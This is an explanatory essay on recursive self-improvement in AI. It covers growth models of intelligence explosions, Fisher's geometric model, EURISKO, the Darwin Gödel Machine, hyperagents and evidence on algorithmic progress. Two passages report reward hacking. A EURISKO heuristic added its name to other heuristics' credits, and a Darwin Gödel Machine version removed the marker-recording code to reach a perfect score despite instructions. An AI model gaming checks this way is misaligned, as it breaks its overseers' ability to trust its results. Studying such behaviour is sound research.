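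The size of δ affects only the number of generations. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as, say, 100 times human intelligence. Reaching that level from human intelligence takes 49 generations at 10 per cent per generation and 463 at 1 per cent. If each generation took three months, roughly the time it takes to train a leading model, this would take about 12 years at 10 per cent and 116 years at 1 per cent.

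The induction needs a premise that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption and describes several ways it could fail. Gains might shrink, with a 10 per cent increase leading to only 5 per cent in the next generation, 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on. Each generation would be smarter than the last, but intelligence would never exceed about 1.21 times its starting level. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Chalmers replies that it would be enough for the thesis to hold for one class of systems over perhaps 100 generations.

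In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that Chalmers's defence of the singularity hypothesis fails to overcome the case for scepticism, because the hypothesis depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. The induction shows what follows from the proportionality thesis but gives no evidence for it, so it can't answer this objection.

Evidence would have to come from measuring how much each generation improves on the last, and the result depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A program that gains a constant 100 Elo points with each version multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each time.

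### Ord's theorem

Ord's August 2026 paper adds time to Chalmers's induction, which only counts generations. Ord writes *A*ₙ for a system's ability after *n* cycles and *T*ₙ for the generation time of the *n*th cycle. He asks under what conditions ability would pass every finite level before some fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. According to his theorem, this happens exactly when two conditions hold.

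- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite number. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains add up to infinity. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite however large the gains are. If the gains add up to a finite number, ability has a ceiling however short the cycles are. Growth is explosive when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains don't, because infinitely many cycles then finish before a fixed date and together carry ability past every level.

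**Constant gains, with cycles that halve.** A system starts with an ability of 1 and gains 1 unit per cycle. The first cycle takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many cycles fit into one year, so there is a singularity at the end of it. After ten cycles the system has reached 11, with about eight and a half hours left in the year. After twenty it has reached 21, with thirty seconds left.

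**Huge gains, with cycles of fixed length.** Each cycle takes three months and adds the square of the current ability. Ability starts at 1 and reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first year. It passes 3 million after fifteen months and 10 trillion after eighteen. But only four cycles fit into a year, so ability is finite on every date and there is no singularity.

**Solomonoff's doublings.** The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a model of this kind in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems take over the research. Once they have doubled the speed of computers, they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years. A day and a half before then, computers are about a thousand times faster than at the start,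 and two minutes before, about a million times faster. Chalmers adds to this model that each generation of AI systems is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. Intelligence then becomes infinite by the same date, though after twenty generations it has risen less than sevenfold.

These results should make us careful with the word "singularity". The huge gains at fixed intervals would feel far more drastic to live through than the constant gains, even though only the constant gains lead to a singularity. In the constant-gain case, the 57th cycle would already have to be shorter than one tick of a four-gigahertz processor, yet the system's ability would be less than 60 times its starting level. The theorem classifies growth by what would happen if it never met a physical limit. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite ability, and he treats a predicted singularity as a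 sign that the model must stop matching reality before then.

A small difference in how quickly improvement cycles shorten can determine whether there is a singularity. Cycles of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on take infinitely long in total, so there is no singularity, although about 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years. If the cycles instead last 1 year, ¼ year, ⅑ year and so on, infinitely many of them finish within 20 months. The total gain similarly depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on add up to infinity, whereas gains that halve each time have a finite sum.

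### Why cycles can't keep getting shorter

Ord thinks there is very probably a minimum generation time. Rewriting a harness may take only seconds, but loops that fast change only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness while its weights stay the same would probably stop improving after a while.

AI might also speed up training, which would shorten the slower loops. Ord expects this to run into a limit as well, because producing a new model will always take some minimum amount of time. That minimum rules out a singularity, however fast the gains grow.

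Small gains can produce explosive growth, in the ordinary sense of the word, if they come often enough. If each cycle takes a day and improves ability by 1 per cent, ability multiplies by about 38 in a year. If each cycle takes three months, the same gain per cycle adds only about 4 per cent. Safety therefore depends a great deal on which part of the system produces the gains. Ord expects most of the loops that could run daily to run out of improvements soon, while the loops with more room for improvement take months.

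Ord describes a plausible course of events in which progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each cycle of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate itself rises. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as the system approaches some limit on its ability. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit ten years of progress into each year.

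Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about the floor with different equations. He defines a reproduction number as the strength of the feedback from better AI to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above one, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one later. More researchers and computing power can speed this up, but the extra improvement can multiply by the reproduction number at most once per cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a three-month cycle, it can grow at most about fivefold in a year. Faster growth would need shorter cycles or stronger feedback.

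### How a loop dies out

An optimising compiler that works on its own code is the simplest example of a loop that stops. Yampolskiy takes the example from Francis Heylighen. The first pass brings a gain of 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent. If the gains keep shrinking in that ratio, the third pass brings 0.45 per cent and the fourth less than 0.07, and the compiler's speed levels off near 1.24 times the original. The loop stops because the compiler gets faster at applying its rules but gets no new rules, so in Chalmers's terms the ability that improves is not the ability to design.

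The computer scientist Matt Mahoney found a more general limit, which Yampolskiy also reports. Mahoney considered a program that takes no information from outside and outputs an improved version of itself, which then does the same, and so on. He measured the information in each version by its algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce it, and proved that the complexity of the *n*th version grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. This is because running the process *n* times from the first version produces the *n*th, so a full description needs only the first version and the number *n*. Writing down the number one million takes about 20 bits, so after a million rounds of self-improvement the program contains at most about 20 bits more information than it did at the start, plus a fixed overhead.

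Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. This is true of knowledge about the outside world, but a program can become far more useful without gaining information in Mahoney's sense. A table of perfect moves for noughts and crosses follows entirely from the rules, yet a player who uses it will never lose. A closed loop might achieve a great deal by working out what its starting knowledge implies. The bound also doesn't apply to AI laboratories, whose systems constantly take in new data and the results of experiments.

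Yampolskiy mentions two other ways a loop can fail. As a system becomes more complex, it may need disproportionately more intelligence to understand itself, and a program that could once analyse all of its own code may lose that ability. Harmless-looking bugs may also build up over generations until the system misjudges which of its successors are better. The loop would then keep running, and might keep showing gains, while the system got worse.

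Some loops sustain themselves for a while and then stall, although Yudkowsky argued that a loop does one or the other. In one version of Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as the system approaches the limit of what its research approach can achieve. With his illustrative values, the difficulty is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 at four-fifths of the way. If the strength of the feedback stayed at 5, the reproduction number would start at 2.5, fall to 1 at three-fifths of the way, and stay below 1 after that.

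### The condition in economic models

Even when each improvement helps to produce the next, this positive feedback may be far too weak to cause runaway growth. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a forum post, gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year on making widgets and invests $5 million in a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. The company saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than sixteen years to get its money back.

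Economists make this precise with a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and Ord explains how it applies to AI. *A* now stands for the efficiency of AI software, so doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling *A* also makes each further percentage gain 2^β times as hard to find. With computing power held fixed, the growth rate of *A* is therefore proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and growth speeds up exactly when λ is larger than β.

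Suppose λ is 0.8. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 19 per cent less time than the one before. If the first took a year, infinitely many would fit into about five years and four months. If β is 1, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing. The singularity when β is 0.5 arises because every improvement in the equations feeds back immediately, as if the generation time were zero. If each generation took some minimum time, the same β would give rapid growth but no singularity.

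In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the loop is now by asking whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Their condition for this is that the product of three quantities exceeds one: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, and how much better algorithms add to capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

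They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. Data from the research group Epoch AI suggest that tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort without outside help, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 points over roughly the period in which this uplift developed, so each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and even if it were right, the loop would not sustain itself. That would have required an uplift of roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

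I would not put much weight on the gap between 9 and 15 per cent.

The estimates behind it vary too much. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent per point, and the loop would already exceed it. But research effort may be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

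The strength of the loop is also changing. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each extra point to rise. They cite Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. At 9 per cent per point, the three quantities multiply to about 0.56, which is below the threshold. If outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop of that strength still eventually makes algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be otherwise.

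Several weak loops can also combine into a strong one. In Burtsev's model, if a laboratory with a reproduction number of 0.6 works alone, its gains fade. If two such laboratories benefit as much from each other's improvements as from their own, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.2, and their gains grow.

An acceleration might still be short. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that uses computing power for two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two use equal amounts at the start, cutting one to almost nothing only halves the total, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other. They call such episodes growth spurts. Better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, in which case a shortage of computing power would slow self-improvement. And AI may get better at AI research without improving as much at other work.

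Ord points out that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on returns over the system's whole future, and that strong returns later can make up for weak ones now. Measurements of this kind over a short period provide some evidence, but they cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

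### What the growth models leave out

None of these equations includes step size. Ord's *A*ₙ measures how capable a system is after each cycle, not how its design has changed. Two systems could follow the same curve, one through fifty adjustments to a single architecture and the other through fifty new architectures. Cunningham and colleagues' model treats a threefold saving the same whether it comes from a better data filter or a new kind of network. Burtsev mentions that a major architectural advance could move the limit further away or strengthen the feedback, but his equations don't predict when one will come.

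Cunningham and colleagues think AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as when it makes a finished model run more efficiently, and less where checking takes many, as with new architectures. If they are right, an early acceleration would consist mostly of small adjustments, and it could be a temporary growth spurt that ends once further progress requires a redesign.

The models also assume that further improvements are available. Chalmers doesn't find it very plausible that human-like minds are at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a better one exists further away. The possibility is harder to dismiss for a loop that can make only small changes, because such a loop can't reach the better design.

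## How far a search by small changes can get

A loop limited to small changes can get stuck, but each change it tries is more likely to help than a large change would be. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher explained why in 1930, using a geometric model of how organisms adapt. His model concerns random mutations, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher treated every trait of an organism as a dimension, so an organism is a point in a space with *n* dimensions, and the best possible organism for its environment is another point. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* explains that fitness in this model depends only on the distance *z* between these two points. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* and can affect every trait at once.

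Whether the mutation helps depends on its direction. If θ is the angle between the mutation and the direction of the optimum, the new squared distance is *z*² − 2*zr* cos θ + *r*². This is smaller than *z*² only if cos θ is greater than *r*/2*z*. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to the one that leads to the optimum, and cos θ roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*n*. A random change therefore helps with a probability of about

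1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

For an organism with 100 traits at a distance of 1 from the optimum, a minute change helps nearly half the time, a change of size 0.1 about 31 per cent of the time, and a change of size 0.4 only about 2 per cent. Once the distance has fallen to 0.25, even a change of size 0.1 helps only about 2 per cent of the time, so the useful steps shrink as the design improves.

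*Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* describes an experiment that fits this pattern. The researchers followed bacterial populations whose founders had defects of varying severity in their protein-making machinery. Populations from three of the founders acquired an average of between 0.8 and 2 mutations specific to that machinery, while those from three fitter founders acquired none.

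Motoo Kimura later corrected Fisher's conclusion that the smallest changes matter most. A helpful mutation starts in a single individual and can easily die out by chance. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* gives Kimura's formula for the probability that a mutation spreads to the whole population, (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*)), where *s* is the fitness advantage and *N* the population size. In a population of a million, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage spreads about 2 per cent of the time, and one with a 0.1 per cent advantage only about 0.2 per cent. Small changes are more likely to help, but the helpful ones are also more likely to die out, so medium-sized changes contribute most. If the advantage is proportional to the size of the change and all sizes are equally common, the most successful size in the example with 100 traits is about 0.15.

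H. Allen Orr extended the calculation in 1998 from a single mutation to the whole series that carries a population towards its optimum. He found that step sizes roughly follow an exponential distribution, with a few large steps, mostly early, and many small ones. In such a distribution, about 63 per cent of steps are smaller than average and 5 per cent are more than three times the average. Yudkowsky cited this result against Hanson, but it partly supports both of them, since most steps are small but the few large ones cover a good part of the distance. The result also assumes a fixed optimum. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014) found in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* that when the optimum moves, the distribution of step sizes depends largely on how fast it moves compared with how fast the population can adapt.

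Engineers don't pick directions at random, which is the analogy's main weakness. In the example, a change of size 0.4 helps whenever cos θ is above 0.2. For random directions, cos θ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If a good diagnosis raised the average to 0.3 without changing the standard deviation, the large change would help about 84 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. Engineers also divide programs into modules so that changing one part leaves most of the others unaffected, whereas each mutation in Fisher's model affects every trait.

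AI agents that edit their own code are more like engineers than mutations, because they can read the records of their failures before making a change. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) also added a component that predicts how a proposed edit will affect each task, so that the system can revise the edit before a resource-intensive test. The test results are then used to improve the predictor. In four fields, including programming and mathematics grading, the system's average performance over the generations was higher than that of a system without predictions, by up to 46 per cent. Fisher's reason for keeping steps small becomes weaker as such predictions improve.

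### Telling a small gain from noise

A search also has to recognise which changes helped. Suppose an agent passes about half of 500 tasks. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the old and new versions each take a separate test of this kind, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A change that raises the true score by one point will then look harmful about 38 per cent of the time, and one that lowers it by one point will look helpful equally often. Benchmark noise can therefore make a search discard small improvements, as chance does in Kimura's populations, and keep small mistakes.

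Bringing the standard error of the difference down to half a point would take 20,000 tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks helps, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which an agent and its self-edited version each attempted thousands of matched episodes. The edit raised the completion rate from 41.6 to 45.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval for the gain of 1.9 to 5.2 points. Measuring a gain a tenth as large with the same relative precision would have taken about a hundred times as many episodes.

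Picking the best of many versions makes the problem worse. If 80 versions all had a true pass rate of 50 per cent, and each was tested on its own random sample of 60 tasks, the luckiest would probably score about 65 per cent. Only a test on tasks that played no part in the choice can show that it is no better than the rest.

### Getting stuck

In Fisher's model, fitness rises steadily to a single peak, so a search with small enough steps never gets stuck. Software has local optima because its parts depend on each other.

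Suppose an agent edits files by rewriting them in full, its instructions explain how to do this, and it passes 50 per cent of its tasks. If it were given a better tool that replaces single lines but kept its old instructions, it would misuse the tool and pass only 45 per cent. If it were given instructions for the new tool but kept the old one, it would pass 40 per cent. With both changes, it would pass 60 per cent. A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements would never get past 50 per cent. It could reach 60 by making both changes in one cycle, or by keeping the version that scores 45 and building on it. So whether a design is a local optimum depends on how large a step the search may take.

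In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot to raise its torso as high as possible. Many agents wrote rewards that made the robot stand tall. Jumping gets the torso higher, but a robot that is standing tall has to lower its body before it can jump.

### EURISKO

Lenat's EURISKO, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, was the first well-known self-modifying program to run into these problems. His earlier program AM had produced mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984) that Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code for one concept often yields another meaningful concept. AM's rules of thumb, or heuristics, were much longer pieces of code, and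 small changes to them usually yielded nonsense. For EURISKO, Lenat broke the heuristics into many small, meaningful parts so that small changes would again give meaningful results.

Searching by small changes worked for a while. With EURISKO's help, Lenat designed fleets that won a national tournament of the space-battle game Traveller in 1981 and again in 1982. But he also weeded out its poor ideas as it ran, and he credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win. Some heuristics succeeded by exploiting the scoring. EURISKO valued a heuristic by the discoveries it had contributed to, and one heuristic gained a high value by adding its name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries.

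EURISKO could change its concepts and its heuristics, including the heuristics for changing heuristics. Lenat chose the subjects it worked on and supplied its starting knowledge. EURISKO found some better heuristics, so it improved its own method a little, but progress gradually stopped once it had used up the good changes it could find from what it knew. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from Lenat's own accounts.

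### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea with a language model in place of hand-written heuristics. They named their program after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite is worthwhile, but their program tests its rewrites instead.

The program starts with one coding agent, made up of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each cycle, the program picks a parent from an archive of past versions. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and the task's private tests, then proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into its own code. The program then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code,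 even if it scores worse than its parent.

When choosing a parent, the program favours agents that score well and have few working children. An agent with a score of α and *c* working children has a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))), divided by 1 + *c*. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four working children has a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30 per cent and has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent.

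A run of 80 cycles took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported faults in real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, which has exercises in several programming languages. The strongest SWE-bench agents were tested on 200 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so noise can't account for the 30-point rise.

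Most of the changes were modest. One swapped the tool that overwrote entire files for one that replaces a chosen piece of text. Another let the agent make several attempts and had a model pick the best. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, regard such changes as structural because they alter how the agent works rather than just tuning a number. They also note how much the details mattered, as two versions that both aimed at finer editing scored 23.3 and 40.5 per cent.

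Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here are for a subset of 50 tasks, on which the starting agent scored 14 per cent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

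The archive made the largest difference. Without it, a bad edit damages the agent that has to make the next edit. Such edits are common, since about half of the full system's new versions could no longer edit code properly. Building only on the best agent also did worse than sometimes building on weaker ones. Two versions in the final SWE-bench agent's lineage scored below their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Their lower scores may partly have been bad luck in testing, since the standard error on 60 tasks is about 6 points. An archive is useful in that case too, because it keeps good versions that got unlucky scores.

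When the starting agent made every change, progress soon tapered off, as both Hanson and Yudkowsky had expected of an improver with fixed ability. The full system scored 50 per cent against 39, which suggests that it became better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. But if both scores come from 200 tasks, the gap is only a little more than twice its standard error. A larger share of the full system's versions could still edit code, 51.3 per cent against 32.5. Editing its own code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself.

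The search could change the agent's tools, instructions and workflow, but the weights, the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the benchmarks stayed fixed. Some of its improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench harness scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the original. The harness evolved on Polyglot carried over much less well, adding only a little over one point with each of two other models.

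In another experiment, the program had to stop the model from pretending to use tools. The model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text. The harness recorded special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and the researchers' check counted any markers in the model's own text as pretence. One version reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and the underlying problem remained. Another version scored 1.67 without cheating. The check was hidden from the agents, and the researchers found that such cheating was more common when the agents could see it. A search by small steps keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not it solves the problem.

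### Letting the improver change too

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed change, and the program couldn't alter it. *Hyperagents* removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that can edit both the part of itself that does the tasks and the part that makes the changes. In the main experiments, the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

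On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the earlier system, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark. They did better on other tasks, such as predicting whether conferences had accepted a research paper, where their score on papers held back for testing rose from 0 to 0.71. An agent designed by people scored 0.63. The score of 0 exaggerates the gain, because the starting agent failed only by answering in the wrong format. The earlier system scored 0.59 after people rewrote its procedure for this task, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant.

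Zhang and colleagues also measured the ability to improve agents separately from the ability to do tasks. They froze each improver, gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for grading olympiad mathematics, a field it had never worked in, and measured the best agent's gain on hidden problems. The typical gain was zero for the starting improver and close to zero for improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine, even after people had adapted that system to other fields. Improvers that had evolved as hyperagents achieved a substantial gain, nearly all of it from the improving part of the program. They had acquired general methods such as keeping a permanent memory and tracking past scores.

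This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than a rising benchmark score, but it is still limited. The starting agent for mathematics also scored zero because it formatted its answers wrongly, so some of what transferred may have been skill at fixing such basic faults. The researchers don't claim that improvement accelerated. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude that most self-improvement loops level off quickly and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

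Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses which agents to build on by the performance of all their descendants, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). This is a response to local optima, since a mediocre agent may lead to a much better one. Reported scores for later systems are far higher than the original's. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions one that scored 78.3 per cent on a 60-task portion of SWE-bench, but that system used a newer language model, so it's unclear from the score alone how much the model contributed and how much the search did.

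### Do harness edits hold up on hidden tasks?

A harness that improves only on the tasks used to evolve it has gained little general ability. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seemed to show that the gains are general. A model with fixed weights studies its own failures and proposes minimal edits to its harness that make it, for example, create the required output file earlier or give up on a command that keeps failing. The paper tested three models on three benchmarks, and all nine combinations improved on tasks whose records the model had never seen. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, one model's score on tasks with unseen records rose from 40.5 to 61.9 per cent.

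But those tasks were not fully hidden. The system accepted an edit only if it raised the score on the visible tasks, the unseen tasks, or both, and lowered neither. The unseen tasks therefore helped select the edits, and lucky results on them could have raised the final score. The model also proposed each edit from within its current harness, so it could have become a better editor, but the experiment measured only how well it did its tasks.

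Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran a stricter test with a different system of this kind. They evolved harnesses on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, used 10 more to choose the best one, and tested it on 34 tasks not used in either stage. The average score across three models was 63.2 per cent both before and after evolution. With 34 tasks, the standard error of a single score is about 8 points, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed, but a gain of 20 points would have been hard to miss.

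In the same study, repeated attempts made better use of computing power than evolving the harness did. When the system could use a task's tests, trying the task five times and keeping an answer that passed averaged 82.0 per cent. Evolving the harness on a similar budget averaged 69.7 per cent, against 67.6 for the original harness. New tasks often don't come with tests that can be used to select answers. But even when the model had to judge its own attempts, repeated attempts reached 72.3 per cent, while harness evolution ended slightly below its starting score.

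Other results are mixed. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the gains shrank or vanished on new tasks. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness evolved on three tasks helped with similar tasks and with another model, but not clearly with unrelated kinds of work. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) found that larger sets of tasks didn't consistently produce better harnesses. But *Raven* (2026) reports gains on withheld tasks in all seven of its benchmarks, with the model's weights fixed. Small edits can produce some general improvement, but how much seems to depend on the starting harness and on how closely the new tasks resemble the old ones.

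Wang and colleagues found the largest gains in unfamiliar video games, where the agents had much more room to improve and received detailed feedback as they played. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where the player must work out the rules, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could edit its memory, skills and tools during play. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. This fits Fisher's picture, in which a design far from its optimum has more helpful changes within reach. But the agents adapted their harnesses to each game separately, and the experiment did not test whether these adaptations would help in other games.

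## What the record of AI research shows about step size

Experiments on self-editing harnesses run for days or weeks, but people have been improving language models for much longer. Their record gives some idea of how much small adjustments and new designs have each contributed. Researchers usually measure this progress as training efficiency. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power doubles efficiency.

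Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains of this kind mostly to the accumulation of many incremental changes, and much less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined the components of networks to find the sources of the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and their results suggest that breakthroughs contributed more than incremental changes.

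### Taking a modern network apart

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to see how much it matters. They varied components of a small transformer, such as the way it encodes each word's position or the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce error, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same error. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and switching between common schedules for the size of the weight adjustments made almost no difference.

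The gains also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from switching to a transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together brought only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding generous published estimates for changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, such as better training data, raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by testing networks of different sizes. Before 2017, the standard design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a text one word at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. A transformer instead compares each word directly with the words before it. The researchers trained LSTMs and modern transformers with between 1.6 million and about 29 million weights. They also trained a "retro" transformer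 with four later refinements undone.

The retro and modern transformers improved at almost the same rate as computing power grew, so the refinements saved about the same proportion of computing power at every size. The LSTM fell further behind. It needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the modern transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Because efficiency gains multiply, the last column of the table gives each share on a logarithmic scale.

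| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| New balance between network size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The total is about 3,360-fold, and the older estimate is 6.5 times that. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, many small innovations they missed, or errors in their extrapolation.

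The switch to transformers was a radical redesign with a huge gain. The change in the second row was a tiny step by comparison. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing extra computing power between a larger network and more training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the rule gave too little to the text and that both should grow equally. Adopting the new rule changed only the network's size and how long it trained, not its design. Yet it brought a larger gain than all the other refinements in the last row combined. The figure is calculated by assuming that developers had followed the old rule, and for many models nobody outside knows whether they had.

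The last row includes mixture-of-experts networks, which contain many specialised parts and run only a few of them on each word. Anthropic names this design alongside the transformer as one of the few "eureka" moments in recent AI. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a roughly twofold gain. That is less than the gain from a corrected ratio, so ranking these two changes by size would have put their gains in the wrong order.

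Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been less steady than smooth trend lines suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. This resembles the pattern Yudkowsky expected in 1998. But their record contains only one redesign that mattered this much, the transformer, and one case is too few to estimate how often such redesigns occur. The transformer also built on earlier work. Researchers had already added attention, its mechanism for comparing words, to older translation networks, and the transformer kept attention but dropped the word-by-word processing. Hanson could fairly count it as one more addition to a large stock of smaller insights.

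### Why a redesign can look small in a small test

An improvement can reduce the computing power needed by small and large models by different proportions, as the LSTM comparison shows. Older estimates used the same proportion for every size, so a method that halved the computing power needed by a small model was assumed to halve it for a large one too.

As computing power *C* grows, the part of a network's error that training can remove falls roughly in proportion to *C*^(−*p*), so a larger *p* means faster improvement. Suppose an old design has exponent *p* and a new one has exponent *q*. To match the error the old design reaches with computing power *C*, the new design needs less computing power by a factor proportional to *C*^(1 − *p*/*q*). If the exponents are equal, this factor is the same at every scale. If *p* is 0.075 and *q* is 0.1, it grows with the fourth root of *C*. A new design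 that is twice as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations is then 200 times as efficient at 10²³, because the fourth root of a hundred million is 100.

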